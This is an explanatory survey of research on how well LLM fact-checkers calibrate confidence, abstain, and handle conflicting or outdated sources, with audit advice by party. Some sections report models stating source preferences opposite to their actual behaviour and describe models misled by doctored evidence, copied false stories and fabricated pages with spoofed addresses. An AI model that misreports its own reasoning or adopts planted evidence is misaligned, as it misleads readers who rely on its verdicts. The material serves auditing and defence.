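Suppose a checker gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.5 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.075. Its Brier score is 0.225, not much better than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% confidence every time. A platform that used only the 90% verdicts would have 50% coverage and a selective accuracy of 75%, compared with an accuracy of 67.5% if it used them all.

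A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its calibration error is close to zero, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. Given 100 open mathematical conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra put its chance of resolving them at 62% on average and resolved about 10%, yet its confidence ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71. Lowering all of its estimates would fix most of the overconfidence, but no adjustment would make the first model's constant 30% useful for ranking answers.

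### Calibration by party

Suppose now that the 100 verdicts at 90% confidence concern 50 claims from party A and 50 from party B, and that the checker is right about 45 of party A's claims and 30 of party B's. It is perfectly calibrated on party A's claims, with 90% accuracy, but overconfident by 30 points on party B's, with 60% accuracy. The overall figures show only a 15-point gap in that bin and a calibration error of 0.075. If a platform used these verdicts to label posts, about 10% of its labels on party A's posts and 40% of those on party B's would be wrong.

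Correcting the overall figure can make a difference between parties harder to see. If the company noticed the 15-point gap and changed every 90% to 75%, the expected calibration error across all the claims would be zero, but the checker would be underconfident about party A by 15 points and overconfident about party B by 15. An auditor has to calculate calibration separately for each party and check whether the errors are true claims called false or false claims called true, since the two do different kinds of harm. Comparing the parties takes a lot of claims. If the checker is right on 45 of 50 claims for one party and 30 of 50 for the other, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but a difference between 45 and 40 could easily be.

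A model can show such a gap without having any political preference. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they averaged 88% confidence but got 79% of answers right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was close. On average, they put the chance of being within a year of the true age at 34%, but the real probability was about 10%.

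People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. A checker with poorer sources on party B's subjects could therefore be overconfident about party B's claims.

Many calibration results come from trivia questions and scientific claims, which can't be grouped by party. *Polistemics* (2026) is more relevant to partisan skew because it tested how models relay parties' positions around elections in Germany and the Netherlands. The models often answered confidently when the evidence was vague or contradictory. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Netherlands' BBB, they typically merged contradictory evidence into a single position without flagging the conflict. The disparities were specific to particular models and parties, with no general left–right pattern, so an audit that compares only left with right could miss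 them.

Grimbly's study compares languages, but its method would also work for comparing political parties. Grimbly gave models of up to 32 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The models' confidence, measured from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model answered the African-language questions it was most confident about first, it could answer 7.6% of them before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English. Even a perfect ranking would have allowed only 51%, because the models got about half as many questions right in the African languages as in English.

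Grimbly also recalibrated the models separately for each language, which cut the calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. Coverage stayed the same, because recalibration changes the confidence scores but not their order. Grimbly cautions that the questions may be harder for the models in those languages, and that this comparison can't distinguish that from weaker confidence. Either explanation has the same practical result for a Wolof speaker. A political audit could likewise set an acceptable error rate and report what share of each party's claims the checker can judge without exceeding it.

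### Results on fact-checked claims

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the confidence of nine models on 5,000 claims that 174 fact-checking organisations had assessed in 47 languages. The study used four styles of prompt and tested the models on claims that appeared after their training data ended. The smaller models were highly confident and less accurate, while the larger ones were more accurate and less confident. The paper likens this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their ability. The performance gaps were widest for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South. Organisations with little money usually run smaller models, so the most overconfident models may be used where the fewest people are available to catch their mistakes.

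Lower confidence doesn't always mean better calibration, because a model can be less confident than it should be. The same pattern appears in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, which reports figures for 12 models, all now old. GPT-3.5 answered 49% of the questions correctly but reported 82% confidence on average. GPT-4o answered 74% correctly but reported 63% confidence, so it was underconfident. Its confidence was also nearly the same when it was right (64%) as when it was wrong (59%), so it would help a doctor very little in deciding which answers to double-check.

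Newer models do better, though not uniformly. In *ConfidenceBench*, the larger model of a generation was consistently better calibrated than the smaller ones. That fits the results of Qazi and colleagues, since a small model that is confident and often wrong is by definition badly calibrated. Five of the 15 models scored worse than a program that guessed at random among the four options and reported 25% confidence. The worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of Google's newest. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this finding is weak because the two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both had Brier scores of 0.103.

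The five models Lenz compared agreed much less on their confidence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44) than on their verdicts, so one model's stated confidence isn't a substitute for another's.

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on stated confidence in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*. Their method combines two signals:

certainty = |probability of "true" − probability of "false"|

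consistency = 1 − average contradiction between the model's explanations

To measure consistency, researchers prompt the model to explain a claim several times assuming it is true and several times assuming it is false. A separate program then estimates how strongly the two sets of explanations contradict each other. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer will mention Canberra under either assumption, so its explanations agree. The explanations of a model that hasn't learned it are more likely to follow the assumption.

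If certainty and consistency are both high, the system answers from memory. If only certainty is high, it searches for evidence on the points where the explanations conflict. If only consistency is high, it first works out what information is missing, then searches for it. If both are low, it runs a longer search over several rounds.

Calibration improved on all three sets of claims. Compared with stated confidence, the expected calibration error fell from 23.5 to 12.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, and from 39.4 to 20.8 points for GPT-4o mini on claims that require several facts from Wikipedia. These are large improvements, but confidence that is off by 13 to 21 points on average is still a poor basis for labelling posts. The method also inflates certainty by setting it to 1 whenever the two most likely tokens give the same verdict. If a model gave "True" a probability of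 40%, "true" 30% and "False" 29%, it would count as fully certain, although the two verdicts are only 41 points apart. A model with firm but outdated knowledge could also score high on both signals and never search.

Firmly held mistakes are a general problem for methods of this kind. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split each answer into separate claims and gave each one its own confidence, so that a reader could see which sentence to doubt. With GPT-4o, the expected calibration error was 0.006 on ordinary trivia and 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions and false premises. The model produced the misconceptions fluently and with high confidence, and the method passed that confidence on. Fact-checkers spend much of their time on popular misconceptions, so calibration results from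 trivia probably flatter a model that will work as a fact-checker. (Faulty reference verdicts distort results in the other direction, because a right answer that the reference marks as wrong looks just like overconfidence.)

### Knowing when to abstain

Low confidence is useful mainly if it stops the checker from giving a bad verdict. Auditors usually struggle to test this, because they can't easily tell when abstaining was the right choice. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, solved this problem by pairing 300 AVeriTeC claims with passages written for other claims, so that the supplied evidence didn't support any verdict. Their systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model can recall an answer from training, but a reader couldn't have checked them against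 the supplied evidence.

When the researchers restored the evidence, a 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family judged only 156 correctly. The larger models abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide. In this test, then, they were no better at identifying the claims that called for caution.

Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a GPT-5.4 system that could search the web, search academic papers, run code and answer "uncertain". (Yang abbreviates the system's name to ECE, which is also the usual abbreviation for expected calibration error.) Yang compared it with three simpler uses of the same model, all of which had to answer, on 95 claims:

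| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 from memory | 92 | 3 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 with written reasoning | 92 | 3 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Yang's system | 87 | 2 | 6 | 0.051 | 0.039 |

Yang emphasises that the system was 97.8% accurate on the claims it answered, but plain search was 97.9% accurate on all 95. Both made two mistakes, so abstaining on six claims didn't reduce the number of wrong verdicts compared with search. Three of the six claims were true and three false, and the system had classed the evidence for five of them as ordinary web material. Abstaining might help on harder claims, but the model got 92 of these 95 right from memory, which left few mistakes to avoid.

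The system's worse calibration is largely due to how abstentions are scored. For the Brier score, Yang treats each abstention as a 50% answer, which gives that claim a squared error of 0.25. Without the six abstentions, the system's score would be about 0.024, close to the 0.021 for search. For the calibration error, Yang counts every abstention as a wrong answer but keeps the model's stated confidence, so a model that is 90% sure that the evidence is inadequate looks badly overconfident. It would be fairer to calculate calibration only on the answered claims and report coverage beside it.

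*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets the threshold more formally, using statistical calibration to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a fixed limit with high probability. It also lets the model search the web before giving up on a question, which recovered a substantial share of the answers it would otherwise have withheld. But such a limit applies to the average over all claims, so an overall error rate of 5% could mean 1% for one party and 9% for another with the same number of accepted verdicts. A platform that wants the guarantee to hold for both parties has to set and test the limit separately for each.

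A checker can also keep its verdict but word it more cautiously. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, examined whether this helps people notice errors. They ranked a model's answers by confidence, rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure, and varied how many they rewrote, from none to all. In most settings, rewriting all or none of the answers worked best, and the improvement was usually tiny. If confidence had identified the errors, rewriting only some of the answers should have worked best. Having a stronger model check the individual statements and flag the doubtful ones did help on factual questions.

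The raters in this experiment were language models, which the researchers had checked against only 19 students on mathematics problems, so the result provides little direct evidence about people who read political fact-checks. But it is consistent with the trial by DeVerna and colleagues, in which a model's unsure verdicts raised belief in dubious headlines.

### Scoring confidence on contested claims

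All these measures require each verdict to be scored as right or wrong, which isn't possible for a contested claim. The usual workaround is to ask a panel and treat the majority's answer as correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this penalises a program for reflecting human disagreement accurately. They used a dataset in which 100 people had judged how one sentence bears on another, and imagined an ideal program whose confidence in each answer equals the share of people who chose it. The program's top answer always matches the majority, so it is 100% accurate, but its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree. Its expected calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. To reduce that error, the program would have to report more certainty than the people had.

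A better method is to calculate the model's Brier score, where lower is better, against each answer from an informed panel and take the average. Suppose 60% of the panel says a claim is true and 40% says it is false. If the model gives a 95% probability that the claim is true, its average score is 0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.36. If it answers 60%, the average is 0.6 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0)² = 0.24. If the auditor had treated the majority's "true" as the correct label, the model would have scored 0.0025 for answering 95% and 0.16 for answering 60%, which rewards the overconfident answer.

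For a model's probability p and a panel share q, the general formula is:

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from the panel's disagreement, and no model can reduce it. Auditors comparing contested claims with settled ones should therefore report only (p − q)², or a model will look worse just because more of its claims were contested. For more than two verdicts, Baan and colleagues suggest halving the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability and the panel's share for each verdict. If the panel splits 60% true, 25% false and 15% not enough information, and the model answers 80%, 10% and 10%, the distance is (20 + 15 + 5) / 2 = 20 points.

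The panel has to be fairly large. With ten members, the standard error of a 60% share is about 15 points, so an auditor could hardly distinguish a model that answers 60% from one that answers 75%. With 100 members, the standard error falls to about 5 points. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) uses the same comparison to have a model abstain when its probabilities are far from the distribution of human judgements.

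One objection is that a panel's split measures opinion, not evidence. If 40% of a panel wrongly believed that vaccines cause autism, this method would give the best score to a model that put the probability at 40%. A model trained to score well on this method would repeat public opinion, including its errors.

The method is only for claims that remain in dispute after the panel has seen the evidence. The vaccine claim is settled, so it keeps its ordinary label however many people reject it. For disputed claims, the auditor can give every member the same file of evidence, ask what that evidence supports, and require reasons. Baan and colleagues warn that real disagreement is hard to separate from noise such as careless answers. Asking some members the same question twice would help tell them apart. It also matters whether the split follows party lines. If 60% of the Democrats and 60% of the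 Republicans on a panel call a claim true, the members are probably disagreeing about the evidence. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other do, the average is still 60% in a panel of equal halves, but much of the split may come from loyalty or values, and the auditor should report the two groups separately.

This answers most of the objection, but an informed panel can still be wrong as a group. For example, the researchers PolitiFact consulted about the coronavirus in September 2020 might have formed an almost unanimous panel. Auditors can limit the effect of such errors by dating each panel's judgement and asking a new panel to judge the claim again when the evidence changes.

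## What models do when sources conflict or facts change

When a fact-checking model searches the web, the documents it finds can contradict its prior (the answer it would give from memory) or one another. To study the first kind of conflict, auditors have to record what the model would have answered without the document. For the second, they have to vary the documents and see which ones change the verdict. Both kinds become more common over time, because the model's memory stops at its training cutoff and old pages stay online beside newer ones.

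### When a document contradicts the prior

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, built a test called PAVE for clashes with the prior. They first ask a model for its verdict on the same claim several times without any evidence. If every answer is the same, they class the model as confident about that claim, and otherwise as uncertain. Comparing the answer with the reference verdict then puts each claim in one of four states:

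- confident and right
- confident and wrong
- uncertain and right
- uncertain and wrong

Next, the model sees evidence that contradicts its answer. For claims it got right, this is a doctored version of the real evidence, in which GPT-4o has swapped key names or reversed the meaning. For claims it got wrong, it is the genuine evidence. The persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that the model keeps when it sees the doctored evidence. The correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that it fixes when it sees the genuine evidence. PAVE combines them:

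margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

The margin is the correction rate minus the rate at which false evidence misleads the model. A model that believed every document would have a correction rate of 1, but false evidence would always mislead it, giving it a persistence rate of 0 and a margin of 0. A model that ignored every document would also have a margin of 0. To score above 0, a model has to respond more to good evidence than to bad.

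DeepSeek-V3 had the best result. When it was confident, it kept 71.70% of its right verdicts and fixed 40.75% of its wrong ones, for a margin of 0.7170 + 0.4075 − 1 = 0.1245. When it was uncertain, it kept 44.05% and fixed 66.99%, for a margin of 0.1104. Sun and colleagues add the two margins to get an overall score of +0.235 on a scale from −2 to 2.

The table shows results for all seven models on claims from PolitiFact, Snopes and a collection of numerical claims. The two middle columns combine confident and uncertain answers.

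| Model | Right from memory | Right verdicts kept | Wrong verdicts fixed | Headline margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 70% | 43% | +0.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 55% | 52% | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 42% | 49% | 53% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 51% | 32% | −0.115 |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 62% | 27% | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 40% | 27% | −0.521 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 31% | 34% | −0.661 |

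Qwen3-32B gave far more correct verdicts than DeepSeek-V3, but it changed about half of them when given doctored evidence. An audit that used only good evidence would have missed this. Size seems to help, at least within the Llama 3 family, where the 70-billion-parameter version had a margin of 0.50.

Llama 3 8B would have had a better margin if it had ignored every document. That is a strange result, and part of the explanation may lie in the test. The doctored evidence may contradict the claim more bluntly than genuine evidence does, and the claims that a model gets wrong from memory are probably harder to judge even with the right document. The margin is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a real junk page would mislead one. (Mistral's 15% is also suspicious, since guessing between two labels would get about half the claims right.)

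The models behaved differently when the evidence concerned events after their training cutoffs. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had judged wrongly from memory, then gave the models genuine evidence. Llama 3 8B fixed 97% of its errors, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only 26%. But all the claims were true, so a model that believed any supportive page would have scored perfectly. We can't tell from this test whether Llama was open to new information or just gullible.

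Sun and colleagues also tried to improve how models choose between memory and evidence. Their method samples a model's answer five times with the evidence and five times without it, and uses the answer from memory only if it is clearly more stable. When good and bad evidence were weighted equally, the six models tested with this method were right 57% to 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

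### When the documents contradict one another

Contradictory search results are fairly common even for settled claims. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, turned 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false into yes-or-no questions. They searched Google for each question and had GPT-4 judge whether each of the top ten pages supported or refuted the claim. For 611 claims (19%), the results included at least one page on each side. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these. An auditor therefore shouldn't class a claim as contested merely because pages disagree about it.

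The 611 claims make up a dataset called CONFACT. Ge and colleagues gave small open models the five most relevant passages for each claim and compared several ways of handling the conflict:

- In majority voting, the model answers once for each passage and the most common answer wins.
- Filtering removes pages from sources with low credibility ratings before the model sees them.
- Credibility ranking adds the source's credibility to the passage's relevance when choosing the five passages.
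- With source descriptions, the model sees every passage along with a short account of the outlet's reliability and bias.

The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. These are the results for two of the three models:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: macro F1 | Mistral 7B: accuracy | Mistral 7B: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.4% | 0.66 | 77.6% | 0.71 |
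| Majority voting | 79.9% | 0.46 | 79.5% | 0.46 |
| Filtering | 71.5% | 0.66 | 77.7% | 0.71 |
| Credibility ranking | 67.8% | 0.63 | 75.1% | 0.68 |
| Source descriptions | 73.2% | 0.68 | 79.9% | 0.73 |

Majority voting has high accuracy only because 486 of the 611 claims are false. A program that called every claim false would be 79.5% accurate with a macro F1 of 0.44, so the voting systems did little more than call everything false. On a platform, they would label nearly every accurate post false when the search results disagreed.

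Filtering changed almost nothing, and ranking by credibility made results worse. Ge and colleagues point out that a highly credible source may not have the most relevant evidence. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026), for example, tested five models on political claims with evidence from Google, Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical research. Combining all three sources made the models 9 to 12 points less accurate than using Google alone. Medical papers are credible, but they rarely contain the evidence needed to check a political claim, such as one about a senator's voting record. On scientific claims, combining the sources helped most of the models slightly.

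Source descriptions worked best, though the gain was small. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point improvement in F1 for Llama, but when models answered directly, adding the descriptions raised accuracy by only about 1 to 4 points. The models were small and are now old, so a current system might use the descriptions better.

### What makes a page persuasive

Early work suggested that models were little influenced by the signs of quality that people look for. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and counted how often its answer matched each paragraph. They then edited the paragraphs to see which changes made the model's answer match them more often.

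Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone to a paragraph either made no difference or made it less persuasive. When a line at the top said the text was about the question, the models' answers agreed with the paragraph substantially more often. The models, which included Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early Claude, seemed to be responding to relevance, which anyone who wants to influence a chatbot can easily fake. But Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so their experiment couldn't show whether models would use them.

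Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source directly. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private people and social media users. All of them also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

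That ordering is a sensible rule of thumb, but it could reverse when Schuster and colleagues simply repeated the information from the less credible source. This is a serious weakness for a fact-checker, because dozens of sites often copy the same false story from one another. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. A checker could also trace pages to their origin and count ten copies of a press release as one source.

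Most of the models also rarely abstained. When the tables named no sources, nothing in them could settle the conflict, yet the three OLMo models gave the option "can't be answered" a probability of 1% or less. Qwen2.5 32B did best, giving it a probability of 59%.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for these experiments. Wan and colleagues found little correlation between how convincing a model rated a paragraph and how often its answer agreed with that paragraph over a conflicting one. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 cases, the preference a model stated was the opposite of the one it showed in its behaviour.

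### Disputed ratings and false balance

A checker that uses credibility ratings depends on the raters' judgment, and people disagree about which outlets are credible. The annotators in the CONFACT study rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, while Ge and colleagues report that Media Bias/Fact Check considers about 30% of them unreliable. DeVerna and colleagues used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that Republican politicians in the United States accuse of bias against conservative outlets. NewsGuard denies this.

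Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a checker would inherit any systematic bias in the ratings. Suppose a list rates conservative outlets lower than liberal outlets with the same record of errors. A filter based on that list would remove more of the evidence for claims that conservatives make, and the checker's error rates could then differ between conservative and liberal claims. DeVerna and colleagues tested with a different list when they examined the leftward skew in cited sources. This is a good precaution, but two lists can share the same bias.

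A single rating for a whole outlet is also crude, since an outlet can be reliable on one subject and careless on another. Automatic ratings add their own errors. In one example from Ge and colleagues, a model was asked whether Britain's deficit had come down under the Conservatives. The reference answer was yes, supported by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. A page from Tax Research UK gave the opposite answer, and the model also answered no because the automatic system had rated that site as highly reliable.

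An auditor can limit the problem by running the checker three times, once with each of two rating lists that have different critics and once with no ratings. If a verdict stays the same in all three runs, it doesn't depend on the dispute. The auditor can report how many verdicts change for each party's claims.

Using no ratings has the opposite risk. If a checker gives every page the same weight, a few bad pages can make a settled claim look open, which journalists call false balance. This problem is clear in attempts to measure whether models admit that their sources disagree.

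Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, break a model's response into single claims and label each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. They then calculate two scores, for which lower is better:

ConflictScore-Count = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

ConflictScore-Ratio = average of [contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)] over all claims

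Suppose two of four documents recommend vaccination without qualification and the other two describe exceptions, such as severe allergies. If a response says that everyone should get vaccinated, two documents support the claim and two contradict it, so its ratio is 0.5. If the response recommends vaccination but mentions the exceptions, all four documents support at least part of the claim, so it no longer counts as conflicted and its ratio is 0. A model can therefore improve its score by qualifying its claims.

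Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports from web pages that disagreed, using 100 of the questions from Wan and colleagues. The first set of instructions didn't mention disagreement, the second asked the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and the third gave detailed rules for doing so. Under these three sets, the share of conflicted claims was 51.3%, 50.4% and 50.2% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 53.9%, 52.0% and 55.8% for Qwen3-32B, which did worst with the most detailed instructions.

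These figures may understate how well the models followed the instructions, because good attribution can make the score worse. As Liu and colleagues point out, a careful report might say that one source reports a benefit and another reports none. The scoring program can split this into two claims and count each as one-sided, although a reader would consider the passage balanced.

The method was more useful as a warning to the model. Liu and colleagues told models where their sources conflicted and let them answer again, on a test of common misconceptions. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. On questions with conflicts, the models corrected between 37% and 74% of their wrong answers and changed no more than 4% of their right answers to wrong ones. For example, one model had correctly answered that chewing gum is not illegal in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are. It changed its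 answer to match several authoritative-looking pages that said chewing gum was illegal too.

ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. If nine medical bodies say that vaccines don't cause autism and one conspiracy site says they do, a response that sides with the medical bodies counts as conflicted, and the model could lower its score by hedging. A checker trained to minimise this score could end up including fringe views in every verdict. Before using ConflictScore on a fact-checker, an auditor should separate settled claims, where the model should pick a side, from contested ones, where it should describe the disagreement.

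### Outdated knowledge

Pages sometimes conflict because the world has changed, and many of the errors models make from memory have the same cause. When asked who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, for example, an older Llama model answered Tom Wolf, who had been governor at its training cutoff, instead of Josh Shapiro. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) examined whether anything inside a model distinguishes facts that have changed from those that have stayed the same.

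Researchers built 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies from records of who held each position and when. A fact counted as outdated for a model if the holder at the model's training cutoff differed from the holder in April 2026. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations as it starts to answer, to predict which facts were outdated.

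On facts left out of its training, the probe had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93 for the six models (0.5 is chance). Methods based on the model's confidence, consistency or apparent correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Low confidence was almost useless as a warning that an answer was out of date. That makes sense, because the model had learned the old answer properly, so its confidence in that answer would not be lower.

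A model can contain information about changes that happened after its training, possibly because it has learned how long people usually stay in a job and when a term is due to end. Elbadry and colleagues tested part of this idea with a formula that used only how often a position had changed hands and how much time had passed since the cutoff. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe on the same questions, so the frequency of past changes explains only some of the signal.

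The probe could help a system decide what to look up. If the system could check only 20% of its answers, choosing them with the probe would catch 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a common measure of uncertainty. But outside auditors usually can't read the internal state of a commercial model, and the study covered only models of up to 9 billion parameters and a few kinds of fact. A fact-checker that searches for every claim doesn't need the probe to decide when to search, but it might still use one to give less weight to the answer the model learned in training when a newer document contradicts that answer.

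Search alone doesn't solve the problem, because the results mix old and new pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64.6% correctly with search.

To find out why these two models failed on the rest, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the search had returned the information needed. They then asked the question again with only the correct pages. If the model now answered correctly, they added the other search results back and asked once more. If it then failed, the extra material had misled it. This was the most common reason for failure, ahead of bad search queries and missing pages.

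In a second experiment, they controlled which misleading pages the model saw. These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini:

| Pages shown with the correct evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| All of these, plus republished and fabricated pages | 43.1% |
| The same mix, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

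Old pages misled the model least, because it could often reject them by date. A recent page that answered a slightly different question was harder to reject. One question was who has won Album of the Year most often, and a page from 2026 named Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins. But sound engineers also receive the award, and some have won it more often than she has. A checker that trusted the newest page would get this question wrong.

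The drop when the addresses were hidden suggests that the model had been relying on them to spot the fabricated pages. Swapping the addresses of the fake and genuine pages without changing the text lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, and swapping the dates on old and current pages lowered it by 7.3. The fabricated pages had obviously suspicious addresses. A competent propagandist would choose more plausible ones, so the result with hidden addresses may be closer to what a determined attack could achieve.

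Asking a model to judge every page before answering can raise or lower its accuracy. When the sources included republished and fabricated pages and the web addresses were visible, this step raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. The same step lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%, so it needs testing on each model.

### Breaking news

In the first hours of a war, reliable web pages about it may not exist yet. DFRLab documented how Grok responded in June 2025, when an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv reached more than 6.8 million views on X. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Some replies called the video fake and others confirmed the damage, occasionally within the same minute. Grok also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and cited words that weren't in the video.

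Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies wrongly said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. An auditor who asked only once would have had about a 69% chance of missing that error. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its first known appearance and used it 67 times to reject the video. Its replies improved, though a few still called the footage real.

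Another fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok judged it real after finding reports of Iranian strikes from CNN, CBS News and *Newsweek*. Better source ratings wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the reports were accurate but didn't show that the video was genuine. In another case, though, Grok was suitably cautious about a post claiming that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab looked at more than 170 replies and found that Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

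The war that began on 28 February 2026 provides some evidence that a model will cite professional fact-checks if they appear quickly. That day, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing 160 children and five staff. Posts soon claimed that footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking outlet, traced key footage to Minab, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. According to ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, Grok's mentions of the outlet rose from three on the day before the war to 214 on its second day. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned it 560 times, in 17 languages.

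ASL19 has an interest in showing that its work matters, and it examined only replies that mentioned Factnameh. Its figures therefore can't show how often Grok was right, or what it did when no fact-check existed. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. Still, in both wars Grok did better once people had checked claims and published the results, so its accuracy during a crisis depends partly on how fast fact-checkers work and whether it can reach their pages. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI programs from reading their sites and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

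### Why reference verdicts need a date

An audit of changing claims can go wrong because its reference answers are out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge. One of them, released in 2023, gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would lose a point. Among the questions whose answers can change, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers were outdated by July 2025, depending on the test. On those questions, the tests marked GPT-4o mini wrong for giving the current answer 17% to 24% of the time. These figures are approximate, because an automated search supplied the current answers and human reviewers accepted only about 90% of those they checked.

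Hu and colleagues had the same trouble with much newer questions. They reviewed the leading models' apparent failures and found that some were really faults in the reference answers. In 86% of these cases, the correct answer had changed since the reference answer was recorded, or the cited page no longer supported the reference answer.

A date fixes this only if the auditor knows what the date refers to. For some claims, the fact changes, as when a state elects a new governor. The auditor then needs the date the claim refers to, and can store the reference verdict by period, such as "true until January 2023, false afterwards". For others, the fact stays the same while the evidence improves. The airport video was fake from the start, but nobody published good evidence of that until later. Here the auditor needs to know when the model gave its verdict and what evidence was available by then.

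When better evidence emerges after a verdict, it makes sense to grade the verdict twice, first against the evidence available at the time and then against what people learned later. For a fake video that nobody had yet traced, "not enough information" may have been the best answer at the time, even though it missed a chance to stop the fake. A reply that confirmed the video fails both tests. The auditor can also measure how long the checker keeps repeating an old verdict after better evidence appears, which matters a great deal to people following a war.

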